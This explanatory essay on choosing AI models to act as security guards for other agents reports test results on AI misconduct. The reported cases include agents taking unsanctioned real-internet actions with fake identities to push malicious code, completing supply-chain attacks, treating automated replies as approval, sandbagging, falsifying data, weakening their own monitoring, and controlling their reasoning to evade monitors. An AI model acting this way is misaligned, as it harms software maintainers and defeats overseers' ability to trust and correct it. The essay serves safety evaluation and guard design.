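Tests of behaviour provide more direct evidence. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, asking them to break in and find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused the code.

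About 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. Both of Sol's out-of-bounds actions came from one run. None of the 44 runs by the other five models went out of bounds.

The runs affected one another, which makes the contrast between the two models less informative. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. The two models also come from different companies, so the difference could be due to their training rather than their capability.

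AISI had also made misbehaviour easier by giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs it had misconfigured the task, so the agent wrongly believed the rules allowed no solution. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI points out that the task listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, though AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people. AISI can't be certain when the agents understood that their targets were real.

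The most serious attempts all failed, so this incident is mainly evidence that such attempts happen, rather than that they succeed. AISI warns that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier was in place that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra allow a better comparison because they covered three successive models from one company. The tests were entirely simulated, again with cyber safeguards off. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) explains that most scenarios began with a summary of earlier work, which is how models usually continue a task too long for their memory. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite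 being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

Since these rates count completed attacks, they depend on both a model's willingness to attack and its ability to finish. GPT-5.5 may have been more obedient or just less capable. Astra was the most careful of the three in one respect, because it often asked for permission before attacking and the other two never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks.

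AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, since Astra may have behaved differently after detecting that its surroundings weren't real. AISI also thinks OpenAI's usual safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. That matters more to a firm using the model through OpenAI's ordinary service than to a defender with special access to a version with fewer safeguards.

OpenAI, however, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the launch announcement for omitting independent findings that point the other way, although OpenAI's system card included them. Both sets of results may be correct, since a model can behave better in everyday work and worse when it gets stuck. OpenAI's evidence includes a simulation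 based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, while AISI gave the model difficult security tasks on which earlier attempts had failed. A guard would mostly do everyday work, but it might get stuck when its owner needs it most, while facing an attacker.

OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the worry that existing safeguards might not be enough for future models. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A developer can therefore finish a stronger model before it is ready to trust that model. GPT-6.1 Astra may not have behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra, though, because OpenAI may have become stricter after the summer's incidents.

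### When attempts succeed

The evidence that capability raises the chance of success is stronger. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built without planting any weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gained administrative control of the research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

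A guard with these skills could probably obtain permissions that its owner never gave it, at least on a network like this one. Restricting a guard's official permissions is therefore a less reliable way to limit damage as the guard gets better at breaking into systems.

However, the simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. Its machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove a model could evade a capable security team.

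Skill at attacking and skill at staying hidden may also grow at different rates. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success in simulated network attacks rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for Astra, and success in finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% to 100%. On evasion tasks, Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%. If that pattern held for guards, a security team would be about as likely to notice a more capable guard going rogue, but would have less time to stop it. However, the evasion tasks don't cover everything an overseer relies on, and Astra's written reasoning appears to be harder to monitor than Sol's.

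### Why a weak guard can still be dangerous

An old, weak model isn't safe merely because it would be bad at sabotage. A guard doesn't have to outwit anyone to delete the wrong files or shut down the wrong system. It only needs permission and a mistake. Accidents and deliberate harm therefore need separate terms:

$$R = a_{\text{accident}}\,D_{\text{accident}} + a_{\text{deliberate}}\,s\,D_{\text{deliberate}}$$

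Here $a_{\text{accident}}$ is the chance of a harmful mistake that no other safeguard stops. Greater capability should usually reduce the first term, but it may increase the second by raising $s$, even if deliberate attempts become rarer.

Anthropic believes that its models up to Opus 4.6 could not have reliably hidden a consistent harmful aim across heavy use, so the danger from such an aim should be small for Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 was more prone to unwanted actions than even the early versions of Mythos Preview. This makes it a sensible choice for a job such as reading agent traffic, where a mistake produces a wrong verdict that a person can check, but a worse one for a job that involves changing live systems.

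Weak guards may also be easier to turn against their owners. A guard has to read material that an attacker may have written, which can include instructions meant for the guard. If the guard follows them, it serves the attacker's harmful aims even if it has none of its own. OpenAI likewise treats malicious use of a highly capable model and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to severe harm.

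Newer models seem to resist planted instructions somewhat better. On every such test Anthropic reported, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better. But it was more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions, and without the usual additional safeguards it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. A firm can't assume that a new guard that better resists planted instructions is also harder to misuse in other ways.

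Much of the overreach that developers find has been minor. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. A similar lapse by a guard with the power to stop a company's systems could be far more serious.

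A guard that only reads and reports can do limited damage by mistake, so its owner can accept a somewhat careless model that is bad at hiding its aims. The owner can't make the same tradeoff with a guard that repairs live software, because a weak model will make more bad repairs, while a strong one could hide a flaw in a repair that otherwise works. Having a person approve each repair loses much of the speed that made an AI guard attractive.

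## What counts as evidence that a guard can be trusted

The owner of a guard can measure how well the guard breaks into systems, but cannot directly measure whether it would act against the people it works for. The owner has to infer that from what the guard can hide, how it behaves, what it writes while reasoning and what researchers find inside it. Formal proof is realistic only for guards much simpler than a language model. Most of the other evidence gets harder to interpret as models become more capable.

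### Trust by incapacity

A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims while it waits for a chance to pursue its own. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* (2023) that basically the only conservative way to rule out scheming was to show that the model wasn't capable of it. The great advantage of this evidence is that developers can rely on it without knowing what the model wants.

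Shlegeris proposed using a quiz to measure whether a model can plan a deception without writing out its reasoning. Some questions would be about strategy and others about the model's own situation, such as how much of the code it writes a person reads before running it. Developers would train the model on similar questions before scoring it, because it could otherwise give wrong answers on purpose, which is much harder to keep up while training rewards the right ones. A model that still did badly probably couldn't plan a deception this way.

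The quiz tests only what a model can work out without writing anything down, on the assumption that people can read whatever it does write. A commenter objected that future models might learn to plan in notes no human could interpret. Shlegeris agreed that the argument fails if models have secret notes, so trusting a model because of what it can't do depends partly on its written reasoning staying readable.

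The more capable a model is, the less confident its owner can be that it isn't scheming. An owner who accepted only a lack of capability as evidence of trustworthiness would therefore always have to choose a weak guard.

AI companies have cited a model's lack of ability as evidence that it is safe. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) claimed that the model was unreliable on very complex tasks, was weak at deception on complex tasks and had no consistent dangerous goals. For each claim, the company considered whether deception by the model could have made the evidence misleading. It admitted that it was not highly confident that its tests had brought out the model's full ability to deceive.

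A main claim of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 is that the model could not undermine the assessment of its own alignment. If that is true, good behaviour in tests is stronger evidence of alignment, because the model would have been bad at faking it. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. But it found several of the supporting claims weak, and recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model hides.

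### A model that can sometimes hide

The case for incapacity became weaker with Claude Mythos Preview. In SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model an ordinary task and a secret side task, Mythos Preview completed the side task without a monitor noticing in 3.8% of attempts.

That is still a low rate. If each attempt independently had a 3.8% chance of going unnoticed, two attempts would both go unnoticed about 0.14% of the time. A model with this ability would probably be caught if its plan took several steps, but a harmful act that takes only one step is more worrying.

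Anthropic lists reasons why the figure could be too low. The test puts the secret in the model's instructions, and a model may reveal that more easily than an aim it acquired in training. The model may also have been sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). Anthropic tried many different prompts and a version of the model trained to comply with harmful requests, but neither produced significantly better results. It did not train the model to get past a monitor, because that would have produced unrealistically high scores.

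Sandbagging seemed unlikely partly because scores on the side-task tests had changed plausibly from one generation to the next, and a model would struggle to fake a score that fitted the trend. But the older Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview on two other tests of covert skills, which surprised Anthropic. In one transcript from a separate test of research ability, Mythos Preview deliberately chose a worse-scoring submission to look less suspicious. Anthropic remained moderately confident that sandbagging had not undermined its results, but less confident than it had been for earlier models.

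Trusting a model because it scored low on a test of deception is partly circular. The score is reassuring if the model wasn't deceiving the testers, and one reason to think it wasn't is the low score itself. Anthropic's researchers also read many of the transcripts, which helps, but they would need other evidence if a model became good enough to fool them there too.

### The continuity argument

A record of safe earlier models can provide some evidence that a guard can be trusted. Anthropic reasons that its models up to Opus 4.6 probably had no consistent harmful aim, because people used them heavily and saw no sign of one, and the models were too weak to hide one reliably. If a similar training process produced the next model, it probably has no such aim either. This continuity argument lets developers extend some of their trust in weak models to a stronger one that could hide more.

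The argument depends on the new model resembling the old ones. Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview because of the large jump in capability, but still gave it some because it saw enough continuity in the parts of development that matter most for alignment. Anthropic had also deliberately tried to create misaligned models, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce consistent or subtle misalignment. Those experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, a much weaker model, so the results may not apply to Mythos Preview.

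Corrupted training data could make one model differ sharply from an otherwise similar one. A model could also avoid suspicious behavior for many months to escape detection, and its record would look exactly like that of a safe model. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely for models at the level of Opus 4.6, because it would expect to have seen clumsier failures first.

The argument should also become weaker with each generation, even if nothing goes wrong. Opus 4.6's clean record is good evidence because Opus 4.6 was bad at hiding things. Mythos Preview's clean record is slightly worse evidence, so a case for trusting the next model that relies on it is weaker from the start.

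A developer can avoid this problem by releasing a model that is no more capable than one it already trusts. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low in its July 2026 system card, reasoning that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already rated very low, and showed no new worrying properties. This is a sensible way to vet a guard from just below the frontier, but if the old rating was wrong, the new one may be wrong too. Anthropic raised its general rating to "low" only weeks later.

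### Tests that the model recognises

Behavioural tests can provide evidence about even a strong guard, but only if it behaves in them as it would at work. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes that doubtful. Suppose a dangerous guard would misbehave in 80% of the tests it mistook for real work and in none that it recognised, while a safe guard would never misbehave. If the dangerous guard recognised no tests, it would pass 20% of the time, so a pass would multiply the odds that a guard is safe by five. If it recognised half of them, it would pass 60% of the time, and a pass would multiply the odds by only about 1.7. If it recognised them all, it would always pass, and a pass would leave the odds unchanged.

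A model could realistically recognise that it is being tested around half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by Apollo Research, which looks for strategic deception in models. At the same high reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. At its maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator once declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often expressed awareness of being tested.

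These figures include only what a model writes down. The same study also looked for unspoken recognition by using probes on six models. In all six, the probes distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model might represent this difference internally without acting on it, so the result shows that the models could behave differently in tests, but not whether they do.

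Studies disagree on whether smaller models are less aware that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this awareness grows with model size along a power law across four model families. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models and found no such simple law. Within a family, awareness sometimes rose unevenly with size or even fell. I trust Manek's result more because it covers more sizes within each family. Choosing a smaller guard could reduce awareness, but the owner would have to check.

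Even expressed awareness can be difficult to measure. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness and of a tendency to reason about how its outputs would be graded, though the effects on behaviour appeared modest. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that one of the company's measurements suggested the opposite, and that Anthropic seemed confident this measurement was wrong.

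Developers can make tests more like real work, as OpenAI did when it compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on its employees' past coding tasks. To check the simulation's realism, OpenAI asked a model to tell the simulated continuation of a task from the real one. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol in 2.8%. After excluding the tasks where either model did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better behaviour, though awareness that it didn't express could.

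Another approach is to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic tried this on Mythos Preview by dampening the patterns of internal activity that Anthropic associated with being tested. The model then became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic had no direct evidence that the technique would expose a model that behaved well only in tests.

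Researchers can also check whether an audit works by training a model to misbehave and seeing whether the audit catches it. Anthropic's audits caught the misaligned models in all its earlier exercises, which used models less capable than Mythos Preview. A later audit missed a model that added flaws to code only in circumstances the audit didn't reproduce. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use did detect this behaviour, which is a reason to keep monitoring a guard after it passes its audit.

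### Reasoning that people can read

Most recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a guard planned to shield an attacker, it might write that down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this opportunity to monitor models fragile. Training that rewards only correct results may no longer encourage models to write intelligibly, and new designs may let them reason more without words.

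Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model's written reasoning is complete. But it claims that if a subject doesn't appear in Mythos Preview's written reasoning, the model probably isn't reasoning about it in many successive steps. In one test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on math problems with a paraphrase, and it did just as well, so the exact wording evidently contained no useful hidden information. However, in about 8% of training episodes, a technical error had given the scoring software access to the model's reasoning. This may have taught the model to write reasoning that looked good, and Anthropic doesn't know how much effect it had.

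A guard's reasoning is less trustworthy if the guard can control what it contains. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a test in which 13 models were given problems with an extra instruction about their reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase letters. The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions like reasoning about genetics without the word "chromosome" only 5% of the time. Models often detected that they were failing but still couldn't comply.

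OpenAI later found that Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). At the same length, GPT-5.5 did so only 1.7% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Further training had cut this control more than tenfold in one model from the earlier study, but Astra's control increased during training. OpenAI doesn't know why, though it is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward Astra for how its reasoning looked.

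Astra's reasoning also became less informative when nobody had asked it to hide anything. OpenAI measured this with tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. One kind of test adds a hint to a problem, and a second model, the monitor, must judge from the reasoning whether the hint influenced the answer. Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because its reasoning was short and often omitted what the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, though not in every test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra's monitorability fell even though its alignment improved.

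Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI told it to misbehave and avoid detection. It failed when the misbehavior required long calculations, because a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions always detected them. OpenAI concludes that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

That limit is less reassuring for a guard than for a research agent, because a guard often has to read a transcript and say whether anything is wrong, and it could give a false "no" without much reasoning. OpenAI also thinks it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming on purpose. A guard that deliberately overlooked an attack would look much like one that had missed it.

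Smaller models may be somewhat easier to monitor, especially if they think for longer. In two families of open-weight models, OpenAI found that smaller models had less control over their reasoning, though the difference shrank among the larger ones. Longer reasoning reduced control, and in the tests OpenAI used on Astra, it also generally made models easier to monitor. An owner might therefore prefer a small guard that thinks for a long time to a large one that answers quickly, if both do the job equally well. At least part of the advantage would come from the longer reasoning, and the owner could have a larger guard reason for longer too.

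Larger models may be easier to read in another way. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more than smaller ones do, whatever training they receive afterwards. If a small model writes a clear argument and then ignores it, the argument isn't much use to an overseer.

Developers' choices may matter more than size. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a training method that substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. It also improved monitorability in models without that defect. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so it doesn't teach a model to get past a particular one. But Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more work before writing anything. Experts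 who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further. OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could reveal things that a guard doesn't write down. Anthropic reports in its system card for Opus 4.6 that it experimented with several such methods in its alignment assessment, including attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a model contribute to an output. In its account of Mythos Preview, the company says it had done only limited work of this kind on recent models and treated the results as extra reassurance.

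Manek's results are promising because probes consistently found stronger signs of evaluation awareness than the models' behaviour showed. But in two of the model families, the signs were clearest in the late layers of smaller models and the early layers of larger ones, so an owner who had learned which layers to probe in an old guard might probe the wrong ones in its successor.

A probe also finds only what researchers have built it to find. It can show that a guard recognises tests, but a negative result is weak evidence against a harmful aim that nobody has thought to look for. Running a probe requires access to the model's internals, which is a reason to consider an open-weight guard. A firm that rents a closed model has to rely on what its developer has checked and chosen to publish.

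### Length of service

A guard that has worked for a year without a serious incident has a record that a new model lacks, and some simple statistics show how much it's worth. Suppose that the guard does something harmful in a share $p$ of its jobs, and that its owner notices a share $d$ of those acts. The chance of noticing nothing in $n$ jobs is $(1-pd)^n$. If the owner has in fact noticed nothing, then with 95% confidence

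$$p < \frac{3}{nd}$$

approximately. After 10,000 clean jobs, an owner who would notice every harmful act can conclude that they happen in fewer than 3 jobs in 10,000. If the owner would notice only one in ten, the limit is 3 in 1,000. If the guard misbehaves only when nobody will notice, $d$ is zero and the record proves nothing. Long service therefore counts for most when the guard is bad at hiding.

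The formula also assumes that future jobs will be like past ones. A guard that has spent a year reading logs, without facing a serious attacker, has no record of repairing software or resisting attacks. Anthropic relies heavily on evidence from real use because a model can't dismiss it as a test, but admits that real use may be less varied and less hostile than artificial tests. Anthropic's monitors might also see new behaviour if employees began using a model with a different tool.

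The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* warns against reading too much into the absence of a disaster so far, because the underlying risk may still be rising. That criticism applies to a series of increasingly capable models. It is weaker against a single unchanged guard with the same permissions and the same work, which is a real argument for keeping an old guard. Attackers change, though, so even an unchanged guard may eventually face work unlike anything in its record.

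### Is an older or smaller model better understood?

People who say a smaller model is more trustworthy may mean that they have more experience with it, that they can inspect it more easily or that it is less able to deceive them. Experience depends on a model's age and use, so a small model released yesterday has no more of a record than a large one released the same day. Jobs and incidents are easy to count, but a large count doesn't show how much the owner has learned, especially if nobody investigated the incidents.

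Some studies have measured how easy models are to inspect, with mixed results. Smaller models have less control over their reasoning but seem to rely on it less. Astra's written reasoning was less informative than Sol's, yet a monitor given only actions and final answers did better with Astra, in some tests because Astra more openly acknowledged what had influenced its answer. Manek's work on models' internals shows that models of different sizes can need different treatment, but not that researchers understand the small ones better.

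The most direct measurements are of the ability to deceive. Mythos Preview's improvement on hidden side tasks and Astra's much greater control over its reasoning are both reasons to prefer older models as guards. But these tests compare successive generations, which differ in training as well as capability, so they are weak evidence about a new small model. Older models also sometimes do better, as Opus 4.6 did against Mythos Preview on two covert tests. The tests also measure what models can do when told to, and a model that can deceive may not be inclined to.

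An older model that people understand better may still behave worse. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Astra's awareness of being tested may account for some of that difference. If the rest is real, Sol would misbehave more often as a guard but be easier to catch, since Astra could hide its misbehavior better. Sol would be the safer choice only if someone was checking its work and could undo the damage in time.

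## Guards that are narrow, non-agentic or simple enough to verify

An owner needs less evidence about a guard's aims if the guard can do little besides its job. A designer can train a model for one narrow task, build a system that predicts harm without pursuing goals, or make the guard simple enough that people can prove what it will do.

### Training a specialist auditor

A developer can build a specialist auditor from a model that people already know well. The developer collects transcripts of agents at work, has people label the bad ones, and trains the model to give each transcript a suspicion score. The auditor then reads a transcript and a description of the task, and returns a score and the passages that raised it. It needs no other permissions. In the rating model of guard success, this training gives the guard an advantage without raising its general ability.

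The best chess programs beat every human and can't do anything else, so skill can be extremely narrow. But chess has fixed rules, while an auditor has to understand whatever task someone gave the agent. A screen for DNA orders needs little general ability because it mostly has to recognise dangerous sequences. An auditor looking for sabotage in AI research has to notice when an experiment leaves out a crucial comparison, which takes much the same knowledge as designing the experiment.

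Some of the improvement may come from directing a model's attention, since safety monitors in *The Oversight Gap* did much better, without any training, once their instructions specified what to compare. Teaching a model where to look should add little danger, but teaching it how attacks work may add more, because a model that has studied thousands of hidden faults might also write better ones. The Backdoor Code game suggests that skill at finding faults and skill at writing them can at least grow at different rates. A developer can measure how much each skill grows by testing the model on both auditing and attacking before and after the training.

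Narrow training can also change how a model behaves far outside the task. Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent misalignment* (2025), trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave hostile answers to some unrelated questions, for example that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a security class. An auditor's training examples point out the flaws openly, so they are more like the harmless version. Even so, retraining a model makes its earlier clean record weaker evidence, so the owner has to vet it again.

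A specialist is also likely to fail on attacks that don't resemble its examples. Its score may not show this, because an unfamiliar attack can look just like innocent work.

### A guard that only predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a guard with very broad knowledge and no aims. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Because safety rules are often vague, it would also consider different readings of a rule and raise a warning if the action would break any plausible one. It could refuse questions that start from a nearly impossible premise, because its estimates are unreliable in such cases.

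Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that ordinary safety tests are only spot checks. An estimate of the probability of harm from each action would not depend on the agent's past good behaviour.

The estimate is useful only if the guard is honest. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces unwanted aims to the way developers train current models. The models learn to imitate people and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward answers that people like, which can teach a model to influence people instead of informing them.

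Scientist AI would learn from the same kind of text in a different form. If a Flat Earth Society web page claims that the Earth accelerates upwards, the training data records that the society made the claim. The system has to estimate separately, from all its evidence, whether the claim is true. Training rewards the system only for explaining a fixed body of data, not for what happens after someone uses its answers. It could therefore learn to predict deception without an incentive to deceive.

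The guard compares the risk of going ahead with the risk of holding back. In simplified form, it blocks an action if

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \ge \alpha$$

where $p_1$ is the estimated probability of harm if the action goes ahead, $p_0$ is the probability if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ is the threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to install a software patch. Suppose that the patch would raise the chance of a serious failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The left-hand side is then about 2.3, so a guard with a threshold of 1 blocks the patch. If the patch would raise the chance from 5% to 10%, the left-hand side is only about 0.75 and the patch goes through, although it adds more than fifty times as much risk. The rule responds to relative changes, so an owner might want a stricter threshold for systems that are already in danger.

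The rule also assumes that holding back is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say that an agent's guard needs a conservative action to fall back on. But withholding a software patch may be more dangerous than applying it if an intruder is already exploiting the flaw it would fix.

### The case that the predictor is safe

A predictor could still turn out dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues call it dangerous if using it, even behind the guard's threshold, would raise the risk of some specified harm above an acceptable limit. Their main theorem says that

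$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If the predictors that could exist before training are sorted into groups with about the same error on the training objective, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is short if one assumes that such a $C$ exists, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are in fact small.

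Bengio and colleagues think $R$ is tiny because serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make them all. They stress that this figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

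But it's doubtful that the errors would be independent, because a predictor with one false belief about what harms vulnerable people could make all 10,000 for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues exclude uncoordinated honest mistakes from their argument, which concerns hidden aims, but a guard's owner would suffer from both. They also say that neither $R$ nor $C$ can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that $R$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but a search that found none wouldn't prove it.

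The argument also omits attackers who design their inputs to mislead the guard, a large gap because the guard would have to read what attackers write. The design may still help, because it would treat a planted instruction such as "ignore previous instructions" as a record of what someone wrote, not as a command. Designers also have to decide which harms the guard should predict, and the theorem gives no protection against any they leave out.

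LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, claims in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the design has no tradeoff between accuracy and safety. That is true at most of the predictor's own aims, because people can still use an accurate predictor to plan. Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that one could turn the predictor into an agent by asking how likely each possible action was to achieve a goal. He wants to build such an agent with safety goals included, but accepts that someone could remove the guardrail. A more accurate predictor would also be more useful to that person.

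### Does the predictor have to be as smart as the agent?

Bengio has said that the guard must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, according to Slashdot's *AI Pioneer Announces Non-Profit To Develop 'Honest' AI*. The blocking rule doesn't require this. If a weaker predictor gave uncertain estimates for plans it couldn't follow, a cautious threshold would block those plans. The guard would still be safe, though the owner would lose some useful work.

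A weak predictor may be confident even when it is wrong. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, confident errors should become very rare among the questions the guard normally receives. But an attacker can choose unusual questions, and a much more capable agent might find an action that the guard confidently misjudges, even if such actions are extremely rare. Bengio's view is therefore plausible for judging a capable agent's open-ended plans, but it is too strong as a general rule because some harms are easy to predict however clever the agent is.

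LawZero hasn't yet settled the matter by experiment. Its main result of 2026 is the theory, and Bengio and colleagues leave much of the testing to future work. In November 2026, the research list on LawZero's website included an experiment showing that language models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity, but no trial of Scientist AI guarding an agent. *AI Safety* recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls, which seems wise while the guard remains untested.

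If Bengio is right about capability, the guard will also be expensive. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a frontier-scale model would cost billions. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two countries gave LawZero another C$300 million in September 2026. That pays for much larger experiments, but probably not for keeping up with the most capable agents. LawZero's more immediate goal, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

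### Reference monitors

If a guard is simple enough, people can analyse everything it does and don't have to infer its aims. Computer security has used this idea since at least 1972, when James Anderson described the reference monitor in a report for the US Air Force. The monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a file or device. It looks up the program, the file or device and the kind of access in a set of permissions, then allows or refuses the request. Anderson required that programs be unable to bypass or tamper with the monitor, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

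OpenAI's Control Room resembles a reference monitor because the software running a model has to check with it before the job can continue. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring system showed why resistance to tampering matters. A language model can't meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely, because it has billions of parameters. A designer can still have a language model make the judgments and a small mechanism enforce them, but people can then verify only the mechanism.

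A reference monitor also can't determine why a program requests access. If an agent is allowed to read customer files and send email, the monitor will let it email those files to a stranger unless a rule forbids it.

### A simple controller that takes over

A moving vehicle still needs something to control it after a guard refuses a request. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), uses a simple, proven controller as a backup for a complex one. The complex controller runs the system as long as the simple one could still recover from whatever the complex one does next. When recovery would no longer be assured, the simple controller takes over.

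Sha's examples included the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was sophisticated new software, and its backup used the control laws of the older 747. Boeing relied on the older laws because engineers understood them better, after more than 25 years of experience with them. But the backup only had to fly the plane, not judge what the newer software was trying to do.

Suppose that an AI drives a warehouse robot straight towards a wall. The robot is $d$ metres away and moving at $v$ metres per second. The AI can accelerate it by at most $a = 1$ metre per second squared, and the brakes can slow it by $b = 2$. The robot needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, so the safe region consists of all positions and speeds for which

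$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The guard measures distance and speed every $T = 0.1$ seconds. It assumes that the AI will accelerate as hard as possible until the next check, and lets the AI keep control only if the robot would still be in the safe region afterwards:

$$d - \left(vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2\right) \ge \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}$$

At 4 metres per second, the robot could travel about 0.41 metres before the next check and would then need about 4.20 metres to stop. The AI therefore keeps control if the robot is at least 4.61 metres from the wall. At 5 metres the AI may continue, but at 4.5 metres the guard applies the brakes and the robot stops half a metre from the wall.

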